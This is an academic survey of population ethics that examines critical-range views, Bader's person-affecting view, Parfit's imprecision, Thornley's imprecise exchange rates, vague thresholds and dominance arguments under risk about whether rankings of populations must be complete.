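Rabinowicz accepts that neutrality is greedy but denies that this refutes it. According to Nebel, Rabinowicz grants that adding people has a value that can count against other values. Broome's objection treats a neutral life like a zero in a sum, which changes nothing else when added, but unranked options don't behave that way. If two careers are unranked, a small pay cut in one need not make it worse than the other, but it is still a loss. Likewise, Eve's loss makes L worse than it would otherwise have been, but isn't enough to settle how L compares with J.

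This answers the charge of incoherence, but it makes another of Broome's objections more pressing. Two careers, or the two options facing Sartre's student, are plausibly unranked because each is better in some respect. Broome sees no such conflict when a world gains one more person with a decent life. If adding that person counts both for and against the resulting world, we need to know why it counts against it.

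The first of Rabinowicz's two answers uses his account of parity as permissible disagreement, with different permissible preferences corresponding to different parts of the range. Nebel replies that this restates the view without explaining why anyone may prefer the smaller population. Someone might instead treat each critical level as a separate respect in which a population can be better or worse. Nebel compares this to treating "better according to some pundit" as a way of being a better president.

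On the second answer, the range reflects how good the lives themselves are for the people who live them. A life within the range is neither better nor worse for the person than never existing, nor is it equally good. Only lives above the range are worth living, and even the worst of these is much better than a life that is worse than never existing. Rabinowicz thinks this makes it less repugnant that enough lives just above the range can be better than any population.

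Nebel finds this plausible for lives that mix good and bad, since there may be no exact amount of happiness that makes up for a given amount of suffering. But he asks us to consider a lizard whose whole life is two minutes of mild pleasure, with nothing bad to weigh against it. This life seems barely worth living, and only slightly better than two minutes of mild discomfort. If it is above the range, enough such lives are better than any number of excellent lives. If it is inside the range, we still lack an explanation of why it is not better than nothing. In *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Mozaffar Qizilbash also defends the neutrality of added lives against Broome, treating the old and new populations as on a par.

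### Empty lives and sudden jumps

Thornley sharpens the charge of greediness by considering lives with no good or bad components at all, such as a minute of dreamless sleep and nothing else. Broome calls these blank lives. If we place them at zero and use the range from 0 to 12, ten people at 20 are clearly better than ten people at −20. But add 34 blank lives to the happy population:

- At c = 0, the blank lives add nothing, and the happy population is ahead by 200 to −200.
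- At c = 12, each blank life subtracts 12. The happy population falls from 80 to −328, while the miserable one is at −320.

The happy population is therefore no longer better than the miserable one once the blank lives are added, even though those lives contain no happiness or misery.

Replacing each blank life with a life at 1 that contains only mild happiness makes little difference, since 37 of those are enough. Suppose also that the people at 20 have only good things in their lives, and the people at −20 only bad things. Then the first population is still not better than the second, even though the first contains nothing bad and the second contains nothing good. Moving the range doesn't avoid the problem, because some lives will fall inside it wherever we put it, and enough of those lives will have this effect. Rabinowicz's defence of greediness is much harder to accept here than in the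 case of Adam and Eve, where a person with a fairly good life at least brought something of value into the world.

Thornley's other objection is that small differences in welfare produce implausible jumps, as they did with the total and average rankings. With a single critical level of 5, one life at 5.01 is better than any number of lives at 4.99. With a critical range from 0 to 12, one life at 12.01 is unranked against two lives at 11.99, or even a billion, because at c = 12 the single life has a small positive value and each of the others a small negative one.

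Thornley objects only to some jumps of this kind. He considers a series of lives that each contain a blank minute. The first also contains many hours of happiness, the next slightly less, and so on down to a blank life, after which the lives contain more and more suffering. A jump at the blank life seems natural, because happiness ends and suffering begins there. But a range has some width, so at most one of its ends can be at the blank life. At least one jump must therefore fall between two lives that both contain only happiness or two that both contain only suffering.

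With the range from 0 to 12, the jump at 12 falls between two happy lives. If both contain only happiness and one lasts a moment longer, no number of people with the shorter life is better than a single person with the longer one, even if the larger population has a billion times as much happiness of exactly the same kind. A very narrow range around zero would move the jump to lives with only a second or two of happiness, but it would also give up most of the range's protection against the Repugnant Conclusion.

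### If every difference in size leaves a gap

Widening the range leaves more populations unranked. If we widened it without limit in both directions, any two populations of different sizes would be unranked, because a high enough critical level favours the smaller one and a low enough level favours the larger. In *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, Bader derives this limiting case from a principle about what makes outcomes good, which gives him the explanation that critical-range views lack.

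Bader objects that total utilitarianism treats people as containers for welfare. Parfit had compared the Repugnant Conclusion to collecting the greatest mass of milk in bottles that each hold a single drop. Critical-level views, Bader remarks, only add that every bottle leaks a little. His own view starts from the idea that an outcome is good only insofar as it is good for people:

1. How good a population is depends entirely on how good things are for its members.
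2. We can weigh one person's gain against another's loss, and we can do this impartially, so it doesn't matter who the people are.
3. For any given person, existing is neither better nor worse than never existing, nor equally good, because the two can't be compared.
4. If one population is larger than another, at least one of its members has no counterpart in the other, and there is nothing to compare her life with.

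Nebel describes a method in which we pair each person in one population with exactly one person in the other and add up the differences in welfare. By this method, a population of ten people at welfare level 20 is better than one of ten entirely different people at level 15, by 50 units in total. If one population has eleven people and the other has ten, no such pairing exists.

The third step is the controversial one. Rabinowicz thinks a life can be better or worse for someone than never existing. People usually object that if existing is better for her, then never existing would have been worse for her, although there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. Rabinowicz answers that the comparison holds only if she exists. Since she does, her life can be better for her than never existing, and this doesn't commit us to saying that it would have been worse for her if she had never existed.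 He also notes that we can sensibly wish, for someone's own sake, that she had never been born.

One immediate problem with Bader's view is that it implies that adding a person in constant agony doesn't make the world worse. Even Broome, in describing the neutrality intuition, makes an exception for such a life. Nebel reports that Bader handles this case with a separate moral rule. If we created such a person, we would have reason to shorten her life as much as possible, so we have reason not to create her.

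The view also has trouble with a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A community can conserve its resources or deplete them. Depletion would make life slightly better for a while and then much worse for many centuries. The choice would also affect who meets whom and when they have children, so different people would live in those later centuries depending on which policy the community chose. Depletion might therefore be worse for nobody who ever lives, yet it seems clearly worse.

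If the same number of people would exist either way, Bader can agree, because he can pair them off. But a policy that changes everyone's identity is very unlikely to leave their number unchanged. Suppose that conservation leads to a million later people at 50, and depletion to a million and one at 10. Bader's view leaves these outcomes unranked because of the one extra person, as it does whenever the numbers differ. The range from 0 to 12 gives the right answer here, since conservation has a higher value by about 40 million units at every critical level. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit calls choices that affect how many people exist "Different Number Cases" and thinks that they raise the hardest questions.

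Nebel examines a further rule, proposed by Bader, for choosing between such outcomes. A larger population dominates a smaller one if every group within it that is the same size as the smaller population is at least as good as that population, and some such group is better. A smaller population can dominate a larger one in the corresponding way. Conservation dominates depletion because any million of the people at 10 under depletion are worse off than the million at 50 under conservation. But the rule never counts against a larger population when the only alternative is the smallest one available, so it doesn't apply to a straight choice between depletion and conservation, which has fewer people.

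It does apply when there are more options, with odd results. Nebel imagines choosing whether to have no children, two or three. The children would each have a welfare level of 10, like everyone else in history except the ancient Egyptians. If the Egyptians were at 9, the world with three children dominates the world with two. If they were at 11, the world with two dominates the world with three. He may remain childless in either case, but if he has children, the number he should have depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

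Bader's view and critical-range views both rank all populations of the same size by total welfare, which Thornley thinks is also a mistake. He compares a turbulent life of great joys and terrible lows with a drab life of background music and potatoes. If neither is better, and adding ketchup to the potatoes doesn't make the drab life better than the turbulent one, then the two lives are unranked by the small improvement test. No critical range can produce this result, because each population contains one person and c cancels out.

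## Imprecise and vague comparisons between populations

Critical-range views place all the incompleteness in how much value an extra life adds. Parfit looked for it in conflicts between values, and Thornley looks for it in how much good is needed to make up for a given amount of bad. Broome and Thomas think the hard comparisons are vague. Proponents of these approaches disagree about where one of the simplest arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion goes wrong.

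### The continuum argument

We can compare ten people at welfare level 100 with a hundred at 99, then with a thousand at 98, and so on, lowering welfare by one level and multiplying the number of people by ten each time. After 99 steps we reach 10^100 people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living.

Each step looks like an improvement, because the lives get only slightly worse and there are many more of them. Arrhenius derives the Repugnant Conclusion from such a sequence. He assumes transitivity, a finite series of slight steps between any two welfare levels, and a condition called Quantity. Stated here with "better", Quantity is the condition that for any number of people at a positive welfare level, some larger number at a slightly lower positive level would be better.

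If ten times as many people are too few for some step, we can choose a larger multiple. By transitivity, the last population is better than the first. The same argument works for any excellent starting population.

Parfit denied that the steps are improvements. He thought ten people at 100 and a hundred at 99 are at most "imprecisely equally good", as Einstein and Bach might be in genius, and that knowing all the facts wouldn't change this. The same goes for every later step, however many people we add. Since imprecise equality isn't transitive, the ten people at 100 can still be better than the 10^100 people at 1, and Parfit thought they were.

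This reply gives up Quantity but keeps its weak form, on which the larger population is not worse. Arrhenius grants that the reply might work if the best things in life disappear as welfare falls. But it implies that no number of people at welfare level 99 is better than ten people at level 100, which is as hard to believe as it was for the total and average rankings.

### Different numbers or conflicting values

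Parfit explained the imprecision in two ways. In a 2014 lecture, he suggested that worlds are less precisely comparable simply because they contain different numbers of people. Arrhenius (2016) criticized that proposal in *Population Ethics and Different-Number-Based Imprecision*. Parfit had replaced the explanation by the time he published the lecture in the same issue of the journal, and he later told Arrhenius that the criticism was the reason. In the published version, he attributes imprecision to conflicts between values, such as the quality of the best things in people's lives and the total amount of welfare.

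The change matters for the mere addition paradox, where Parfit wanted to leave A+ and B unranked. A conflict between values could affect how these two populations compare, but a difference in numbers could not, because they are the same size.

In Parfit's version of that step, the best-off people fall from 101 to 99, and Arrhenius supposes that the others rise from 95 to 99. Parfit admitted that such a slight loss of quality hardly seems enough to stop B from being better, but he found the Repugnant Conclusion even harder to believe. Arrhenius doubts that any values conflict here. The best things in life may improve more for the people who rise than they deteriorate for the people who fall. Or everyone may have the same friendships and achievements in both populations, with B only spreading pain more evenly, in which case B involves no loss of quality.

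His other objection uses a condition called Non-Elitism. Roughly, it is better if one of the best-off people loses slightly and enough worse-off people gain at least as much, so that they all end up at the same level. For example, one person might fall from 101 to 100 while a thousand rise from 95 to 100. A series of such exchanges leads from A+ to B, so anyone who leaves A+ and B unranked must say that some of these exchanges are not improvements. Nobody loses much in any exchange, and we can make the number of people who gain as large as we like. Arrhenius thinks that even if one person's gain and another's loss were only imprecisely comparable, a large enough number of gains should make the exchange an improvement.

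Parfit's imprecision therefore helps more with some of Arrhenius's six theorems than with others. The first uses Quantity, and the loss of the best things in life gives us some reason to weaken this condition. According to Thornley, the second and third use Inequality Aversion, which can apply to cases where a few people lose a lot and many gain a little. Thomas (2016) notes in *Topics in Population Ethics* that the proofs of the last three elaborate on a derivation of Inequality Aversion from Non-Elitism. The case for imprecision is weakest for these three theorems.

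### Lives with the best things and the worst

Parfit distinguished several versions of Z, the vast population of lives barely worth living. In Drab Z, people have muzak and potatoes and nothing bad. In Roller-Coaster Z, they have all the good things that people in A have, but also so much suffering that their lives are barely worth living. Arrhenius imagines sixty splendid years followed by twenty horrible ones. The best things in life remain in Roller-Coaster Z, so a loss of quality can't block the argument. Parfit said that this version raised questions he would not discuss.

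Arrhenius, crediting Tim Campbell, argues that we can't accept the conclusion for Roller-Coaster Z and resist it for Drab Z:

1. Suppose that a roller-coaster population at level 1 is better than A.
2. A drab population of the same size at level 2 is better than the roller-coaster population, by Egalitarian Dominance.
3. By transitivity, the drab population is better than A.

A few extra happy days can turn a slightly bad roller-coaster life into a barely good one. It would be strange if they also lifted it above every barely good drab life. This counts against the view that no barely good drab life is better than any barely good roller-coaster life.

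Parfit also held that the value of additional good lives does not diminish as their number grows. Thomas argues that this is inconsistent with ranking A above every such population. Let Z+ contain ten times as many people as Z, and Z++ a trillion times as many as Z+.

1. Compare Z+ for certain with a gamble that gives a one-in-a-hundred chance of A and otherwise gives Z. Suppose that the gamble is worse.
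2. Then A is better than Z by less than a million times as much as Z+ is. Otherwise even the small chance of A would make the gamble better.
3. If value doesn't diminish, Z++ is better than Z by more than a million times as much as Z+ is.
4. So Z++ is better than A.

The argument requires only rough bounds on differences in value, so appealing to imprecision does not answer it. Parfit could have given up non-diminishing value, or insisted that the gamble is not worse however small the chance of A. Neither option is attractive, but giving up non-diminishing value seems the smaller loss for someone who already thinks that no number of barely good lives can match A. Fanciullo argues in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion* that the view still has implications close to the one Parfit wanted to avoid.

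### Imprecise exchange rates

Thornley concludes from cases like the following one that there is often no precise rate at which good things make up for bad ones. He calls his theory the Imprecise Exchange Rates View. Suppose a child may have jelly if he finishes the hundred peas left on his plate. He knows exactly how both taste, yet the trade may be neither worth making nor worth refusing, and that may still be true with one pea fewer.

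In its simplest form, a life contains an amount of happiness h and an amount of suffering s. Given a weight w on happiness, its value is

V_w(h, s) = wh − (1 − w)s.

We add up these values to get the value of a population. One life or population is at least as good as another if and only if its value is at least as great at every permissible weight. Suppose the permissible weights run from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4, one unit of suffering cancels 1.5 units of happiness, and at 0.6 it cancels only two thirds of a unit. As with critical ranges, we need to check only the ends. A blank life, with nothing good or bad in it, has a value of zero at both ends.

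| Life (happiness, suffering) | Value at 0.4 | Value at 0.6 | Compared with a blank life |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 1 | 2 | Better |
| (10, 6) | 0.4 | 3.6 | Better |
| (9, 9) | −1.8 | 1.8 | Unranked |
| (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.6 | Better |
| (0, 1) | −0.6 | −0.4 | Worse |

The life (10, 6) has six more units of happiness than (4, 1) and five more of suffering. At the less favourable rate, making up for the extra suffering takes 7.5 units of happiness, so (10, 6) is worse. At the more favourable rate, 3.3 units are enough, so it is better. The two lives are therefore unranked, a result that no critical range can produce for two single lives. They would remain unranked if (10, 6) had a trace more happiness.

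The view also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. Comparison with a blank life determines both whether a life is good for the person and whether adding it improves the population, so a life can't be good for the person while making the population worse.

Blank lives add nothing at any weight, so they can't offset happiness or misery elsewhere. Adding lives with a little happiness and no suffering always makes a population better, and enough of these lives are better than a smaller number of slightly happier lives without suffering. Both results avoid Thornley's objections to critical ranges.

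Some greediness remains. Ten people at (20, 0) are clearly better than ten at (0, 20), but the happy group is no longer better if we add 112 people at (9, 9) to it. At a weight of 0.4, its value falls from 80 to −121.6, below the miserable group's −120. Thornley accepts results like this because lives can offset goodness only if they contain something bad, as these do. That seems a fair reply, since the suffering of 112 people at nine units each counts heavily against the enlarged group.

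A hangnail can still produce a jump. At a weight of 0.5, (9, 9) is worth zero and (9, 9.02) is worth −0.01, so no number of lives with the hangnail is better than one life without it. But one life without the hangnail isn't better than two lives with it either, because the two are worth more at a weight of 0.6. The lives (1, 0) and (8, 7) are also unranked, even though only the first is better than a blank life. Thornley defends this as a natural result of comparing a quiet life with a turbulent one.

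The main drawback of this view is that it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. If every life in the continuum contains only happiness, each step is an improvement at every permissible weight, and the population of 10^100 people at (1, 0) is better than the population of ten at (100, 0). Similarly, a large enough population of lives containing only a hangnail's worth of suffering is worse than any population of awful lives. The barely good lives in the first case and the barely bad lives in the second may differ only by a gumdrop's worth of happiness and a hangnail's worth of suffering.

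Thornley answers that such trifles matter this much only in lives that are almost empty. A life with six units of suffering, for example, is bad with up to four units of happiness and good only with nine or more. He also thinks we picture barely good lives wrongly. Muzak and potatoes would bore anyone with human psychology, and boredom is bad, so a life at (1, 0) is more like dreamless sleep with one gumdrop's worth of pleasure. This makes the conclusion easier to accept, but it is less helpful in the case of Nebel's lizard, whose two minutes of mild pleasure are easy to imagine without boredom.

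Parfit's proposal and Thornley's succeed in opposite cases. Parfit's appeal to a loss of quality might explain why Drab Z is not better than A, but it can't explain why Roller-Coaster Z is not better than A. Thornley's imprecise exchange rates imply that a drab population with nothing bad in it is better than A if it is large enough. But if the highs in people's lives barely exceed the lows, as in (100, 99), then no number of those people is better than the ten at (100, 0), because each life at (100, 99) has a negative value at a weight of 0.4.

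### One critical level, but no fact about which

Broome keeps a single critical level but holds that it is indeterminate which level it is. If every level from 0 to 12 is an acceptable sharpening of "critical level", a claim that is true at only some of these levels is indeterminate.

This theory agrees with a critical range from 0 to 12 about which populations are definitely at least as good as which others. But where the range leaves two populations unranked, it is merely indeterminate how they compare. For the ten people at 100 and the 10^100 at 1, the two theories give these verdicts:

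| Claim | Critical range | Indeterminate critical level |
|---|---|---|
| The ten people are better | False | Indeterminate |
| The 10^100 people are better | False | Indeterminate |
| One population is better, or they are equally good | False | True |
| The Repugnant Conclusion holds | False | Indeterminate |
| The Sadistic Conclusion holds | False | Indeterminate |
| At least one of those two conclusions holds | False | True |

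The last row gives a reason to prefer the range. A critical level of 0 implies the Repugnant Conclusion and any higher level implies the Sadistic Conclusion, so it is definitely true that one of them follows. If every ranking that implies either conclusion is unacceptable, it doesn't help much that we can't say which conclusion follows. The same problem arises if there is an exact critical level that we don't know.

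Widening the interval below zero doesn't remove this problem, because every precise level still implies either the Repugnant Conclusion or its mirror image, the claim that a vast number of slightly bad lives would be worse than a few terrible ones. Widening the interval can, however, make the mirror-image claim indeterminate.

The indeterminate level does better in another respect. Many people are sure that the ten people at 100 are better. The range makes that judgement false, but with an indeterminate level it is true at every critical level from 1 to 12. That is about 92 per cent of the interval, so if we count all levels equally, we can call the judgement nearly true. Someone who cares most about respecting it might accept the definite disjunction to do so.

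### Is the continuum a sorites argument?

A sorites argument, such as the paradox of the heap, takes many small steps from a true premise to a false conclusion. For example, if a two-metre person is tall, and a millimetre never makes the difference between being tall and not being tall, then a one-metre person is tall too. Thomas argues that some impossibility theorems in population ethics have little more force than a sorites argument.

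He puts the continuum argument into the same form. Call a welfare level sufficient if enough lives at that level would be better than the ten people at 100:

1. Level 99 is sufficient.
2. If a level is sufficient, so is the next one down, by Quantity and transitivity.
3. So level 1 is sufficient, and the Repugnant Conclusion follows.

Parfit denied that his arguments were sorites arguments, because each of their steps is an improvement, while a sorites relies on steps that make no difference. Larry Temkin objected similarly that a series of ever better populations is like a series of ever taller people, which could not end with someone short. Thomas answers that the second premise does claim that a step makes no difference to whether a level is sufficient. The levels also change steadily, as the heights do, but downward. Both objections assume that each population is better than the last,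 and he thinks this may be vague.

He shows how this could work with a simple model, adapted here to whole numbers. Suppose that lives are satisfactory if their welfare is at or above some threshold, and that it is indeterminate which level from 11 to 100 is the threshold. The population with more satisfactory lives is better, and total welfare breaks ties.

- The ten people at 100 are definitely better than any number at 1, because 100 is satisfactory on every threshold and 1 on none.
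- A step from one level to the next fails to be an improvement only if the threshold is exactly at the higher level.
- Each step is therefore an improvement on at least 89 of the 90 thresholds, but on no threshold are all 99 steps improvements.

This explains why we find Quantity convincing. It has no definite counterexample, and each instance of it is definitely true or very nearly so. The same is true of Non-Elitism in the model.

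The comparison doesn't cover every theorem, because Arrhenius's proof with the four populations P, Q, R and S has no long series of small steps. The proof relies on Inequality Aversion, which definitely fails in Thomas's model. If ten people are at level 100 and any number of others are at level 1, moving everyone to level 2 is worse on every threshold. Thomas rejects Inequality Aversion on independent grounds, and points out that deriving it from Non-Elitism again takes many small steps.

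The appeal to vagueness also won't persuade someone who already accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. We have reason to suspect a sorites only if the premises seem true, the conclusion seems false, and the terms are plausibly vague. Mathematicians use an argument of the same logical form to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and nobody suspects vagueness there.

The hardest problem arises at the threshold. Wherever the threshold is, one life at that level is better than any number of lives one level below. So it is definitely true that some level has this property, just as an indeterminate critical level definitely leads to one bad conclusion or another. Thomas replies that standard theories of vagueness also imply that a series of gradually shorter people has a last tall person, yet we don't conclude that everyone is tall.

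That answers the logical objection, but the two cut-offs differ in importance. A millimetre at the cut-off for "tall" changes only which word applies, whereas a slight loss of welfare at the threshold makes a life count for so much less that no number of people can make up the difference. Thomas grants that it is implausible for a small pleasure to matter so much, and claims only that vagueness makes this easier to accept. He also says that his models "do not seem very promising in themselves".

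### Ten excellent lives against 10^100 mediocre ones

The table applies each view to the continuum, assuming for Thornley's view that the lives contain only happiness.

| View | "The ten people at 100 are better than the 10^100 at 1" | The 99 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's imprecision | True | All unranked |
| Critical range from 0 to 12 | False, because neither is better | 87 improvements, then 12 unranked |
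| Indeterminate level from 0 to 12 | Indeterminate | 87 improvements, then 12 indeterminate |
| Imprecise exchange rates | False, because the 10^100 are better | All improvements |
| Thomas's vague threshold | True | 90 almost definite improvements, then 9 definite ones |

Only Parfit's view and Thomas's make the claim true. Thomas thinks his view has the advantage of explaining why each step seems to be an improvement. If two neighbouring populations are merely imprecisely equal, or on a par, the relation between them is symmetrical, so it doesn't explain why we are inclined to favour the larger one. Parfit could reply that unranked options can be closer to or further from being ranked, as Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest, and that the larger population is almost better. He would then need to explain why adding more people never makes it actually better.

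## Whether risk forces the ranking to be complete

So far we have compared outcomes that were certain to happen, but in practice we rarely know what a decision will lead to. A population policy might result in any of several numbers of people, at any of several levels of welfare. Choosing between such policies means choosing between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Some plausible principles for comparing lotteries conflict when outcomes are unranked, and one recent argument concludes that the ranking of outcomes must be complete.

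### Expected value on every ranking

If a function φ gives every outcome a number, the expected value of a lottery is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The natural way to extend an incomplete ranking built from a set of functions Φ to lotteries is to compare their expected values on every function in Φ. One lottery is at least as good as another if and only if its expected value is at least as great on every function, and it is better if its expected value is also greater on at least one. Economists call this rule expected multi-utility.

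As Lederman and colleagues explain, the rule follows from the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms if we drop completeness and state the continuity requirements carefully. The most important remaining axiom is independence, which holds that lottery p is at least as good as q if and only if a gamble between p and a third lottery r is at least as good as a gamble between q and r with the same odds.

Surprisingly, under this rule a gamble can be better than a certain outcome even if none of the gamble's possible results is. Suppose Φ contains two functions, one for each of two objectives, and a fair coin decides between (10,0) and (0,10). The expected value is 5 on both functions, so the coin toss is better than getting (4,4) for certain, but neither (10,0) nor (0,10) is better than (4,4).

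### Opaque sweetening

In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare published a puzzle about two unranked prizes, A and B. Adding a dollar to either prize makes it slightly better, but not better than the other. You must choose between two lotteries that depend on the same fair coin:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
| Bonus | B and a dollar | A and a dollar |

Both lotteries give you an even chance of A or B, and the bonus lottery adds a dollar either way, so it seems better. But if the coin lands heads, the bonus lottery gives you B and a dollar, which is not better than the A you would have got from the plain lottery. If it lands tails, the bonus lottery gives you A and a dollar, which is not better than the B you would have got. You know in advance that the bonus lottery will not give you anything better than the plain one would have, so there seems to be no reason to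 prefer it.

Hare cautiously favours the bonus. Ryan Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* describes Hare's rule, Prospectism, as roughly the advice to choose the option with the best probability distribution over outcomes. The expected-value rule gives the same result, because adding a dollar to both prizes raises the expected value on at least one function and lowers it on none.

Ralf Bader reaches the same verdict in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as great a chance of something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome it gives a greater chance. The bonus and plain lotteries give the same chance of something at least as good as A, and the same chance of something at least as good as B, but only the bonus lottery can yield A and a dollar. Bader argues that we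 should prefer stochastically dominant lotteries even when some outcomes are unranked. Nearly all theories of choice under risk accept this principle for complete rankings, including those that permit risk aversion, so it is hard to give up.

Some philosophers still reason state by state, comparing what each lottery gives on heads and then on tails. They argue that you may defer to your better-informed future self. After the coin has landed, you will not prefer what the bonus lottery gave, so you need not prefer that lottery now. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that such deference fails in simpler cases. If one lottery adds a dollar to A on heads and another adds it on tails, you know that you will care which one you chose once the coin lands, but you should be indifferent now.

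That reply shows only that some future attitudes give us no guidance. Their more direct argument concerns an apple, an orange and poison, spread over three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Second | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Third | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Fourth | Orange | Apple | Poison |

1. Each gamble differs from the one above it only in that the poison has changed places with a fruit. Since the states are equally likely, you should be indifferent to each swap.
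2. By transitivity, you should be indifferent between the first gamble and the fourth.
3. Those two gambles both give poison in state 3, so we can ignore that state. You should therefore not care which of the other two states brings the apple and which the orange, even if you cannot rank the fruits.
4. In Hare's puzzle, likewise, it makes no difference if we swap A and B in the plain lottery. But the bonus lottery is better than the swapped version in both states, so it is also better than the original.

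Someone can resist this by taking into account states in which two gambles give the same outcome, or by caring which state brings the poison. The second option would undermine ordinary reasoning with probabilities, even where every outcome is ranked.

### Negative Dominance and Personal Good

Someone who accepts the dollar may still face problems with other comparisons between lotteries. Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) introduced Negative Dominance, a weaker principle than the state-by-state one. In the form he later used with Tarsney and Spears, it is the condition that one lottery is not better than another if none of its possible outcomes is at least as good as any possible outcome of the other.

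This condition does not count against taking the dollar in Hare's puzzle, because A and a dollar is better than A. It applies only when no possible outcome of the first lottery is at least as good as any possible outcome of the second. It is then hard to see what could make the first lottery better.

The second principle, Personal Good, concerns the people whom the lotteries affect. Suppose that each possible person has the same probability of existing in both lotteries. Then:

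- If everyone has the same prospects in both, the lotteries are equally good.
- If some people's prospects in the first lottery stochastically dominate their prospects in the second, and everyone else's prospects are the same, then the first lottery is better.

The principle applies only when the probabilities of existence match, so it leaves open whether existing can be better for someone than never existing.

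Lederman and colleagues show how the two principles clash. Let Ida, Jon and Kim be three possible people, all at welfare level 6 if they exist:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| p | Ida, Jon and Kim | Ida alone |
| q | Ida and Jon | Ida and Kim |

In both lotteries Ida is certain to exist, and Jon and Kim each have an even chance of existing. By Personal Good, p and q are equally good. The lottery p+ is the same as p except that Jon's welfare is 7 instead of 6. Jon's prospects are better in p+ than in q and the others' are the same, so p+ is better than q.

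But suppose that we hold a critical-range view with a range from 0 to 12. The values at the two ends are:

| Outcome or lottery | Value at c = 0 | Value at c = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| All three people, with Jon at 7 | 19 | −17 |
| Ida alone | 6 | −6 |
| Either pair | 12 | −12 |
| p+, expected value | 12.5 | −11.5 |
| q, expected value | 12 | −12 |

The three people together are unranked against either pair, and so is Ida alone. No outcome of p+ is at least as good as any outcome of q, so Negative Dominance implies that p+ is not better than q, but Personal Good implies that it is.

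The expected-value rule ranks p+ higher, as Personal Good does, since p+ is ahead by half a unit at every critical level. It is ahead throughout because its two outcomes are better than a pair over different ranges of c. The three people together are better than a pair if c is below 7, and Ida alone is better than a pair if c is above 6. So at least one outcome of p+ is better than a pair at every level in the range, but neither outcome is better at all of them.

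Narrowing the range doesn't help. Even if it ran only from 5.9 to 6.1, we could keep everyone else at 6 and raise Jon by 0.01, and the populations would still be unranked.

### From many critical levels to one

The example is the core of two general results. The first leaves Negative Dominance out. Suppose that a ranking of lotteries follows the expected-value rule for some set of functions and satisfies Personal Good. Suppose also that it ranks any two outcomes that contain the same people, that benefiting someone at nobody's expense is always an improvement, that it depends continuously on people's welfare, and that it does not matter who has which level. Lederman and colleagues prove that the ranking must then have this form:

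p is at least as good as q if and only if, for every c in some set S, the expected sum of f(u) − c over the people who exist is at least as great in p as in q.

Here u is a person's welfare and f is a continuous, increasing function of it. If f(u) = u and S is an interval, this is a critical-range view extended to lotteries. Other choices of f can give priority to the worse off, but f must be the same for every critical level in S.

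Let U and V be two populations, and let W be a group of people who belong to neither. One coin toss yields either U with W added or V alone. Another yields either U alone or V with W added. Everybody has the same prospects in both tosses, so by Personal Good the two are equally good. On every function in the set, adding W to U must therefore change the value by as much as adding W to V. Average welfare violates this requirement, because adding someone at 10 raises the average of a population at 5 but lowers the average of a population at 20. The total and average rankings together were enough to make Arrhenius's four conditions consistent for sure outcomes, but this pair fails once lotteries must satisfy Personal Good.

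The result does not limit the size of S, which could even contain every number, as it does on Bader's view. But an unbounded S has odd effects under risk. Suppose one lottery gives a 50.1 per cent chance of two people at welfare level 2, and otherwise one person at level 2. Another gives an even chance of two people or one person at level 1. Everyone who might exist would do twice as well in the first lottery, but its expected number of people is 0.001 higher, so a high enough critical level favours the second. Lederman and colleagues consider this a reason to keep S bounded.

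Their second result adds Negative Dominance, which shrinks the set S to a single critical level and makes the ranking complete. If S contained two critical levels, we could choose a welfare level between them and build a version of the example with Ida, Jon and Kim that produces a contradiction. This proof no longer has to assume that outcomes with the same people are ranked.

Once only one critical level remains, critical-range views lose the unranked pairs that let them avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion. Broome's indeterminate critical level is still consistent with both principles, because each sharpening has a single level and satisfies them, but his view never avoided both conclusions.

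### Incomparable lives

A defender of unranked pairs might blame the expected-value rule, or think that the problem is peculiar to populations of different sizes. The same three authors remove both possibilities in a companion paper. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, suppose that the life of an artist and the life of a banker are unranked, and that a small raise does not change this. Two people face one of these lotteries:

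| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First person an artist, second a banker | First person a banker, second an artist |
| 2 | Both artists, the first with a small raise | Both bankers |

Each person has an even chance of each career in either lottery, and the first person also has a chance of a raise in lottery 2. Personal Good therefore implies that lottery 2 is better. But if an artist's life and a banker's life are unranked, it is hard to see how two artists, or two bankers, could be better or worse than one artist and one banker, and the small raise should not change this. Every outcome of lottery 2 is then unranked against every outcome of lottery 1, so Negative Dominance implies that lottery 2 is not better.

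This argument assumes that if two lives are unranked, then so are two outcomes that differ only in which of those lives somebody leads. It does not use expected values. Replacing the banker's life with non-existence produces a problem for critical ranges. Replacing the two people with whole groups produces a problem for anyone who thinks that, for example, a more equal distribution and a richer one are unranked and stay unranked whatever happens to other people. The argument applies equally to incomparability, Thornley's imprecise exchange rates and Chang's parity, because on all of these views neither life is at least as good as the other.

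Even if every outcome were ranked, some lotteries might not be, for instance because several attitudes to risk are reasonable. Tarsney and colleagues argue that Personal Good goes most of the way towards closing this gap too. Take an even chance of population X or population Y:

1. Replace Y with an equally good population of people who do not appear in X. By stochastic dominance, the lottery is as good as before.
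2. Move those people from tails to heads, where they exist alongside X. Everyone's prospects are unchanged, so by Personal Good the lottery is still as good as before.
3. The result is an even chance of one large population or nobody at all. If we do the same to a second lottery, we can compare the two lotteries by comparing their large populations.

The method extends to any lottery with finitely many outcomes whose probabilities are fractions. It assumes that a different group of people can always realise an equally good outcome, which some who defend leaving populations unranked would deny.

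The paper is now titled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, and Tarsney lists it as forthcoming in the *Philosophical Review*. The authors draw different conclusions from its results. Spears takes them as an argument against incompleteness, Lederman rejects Negative Dominance, and Tarsney rejects Personal Good.

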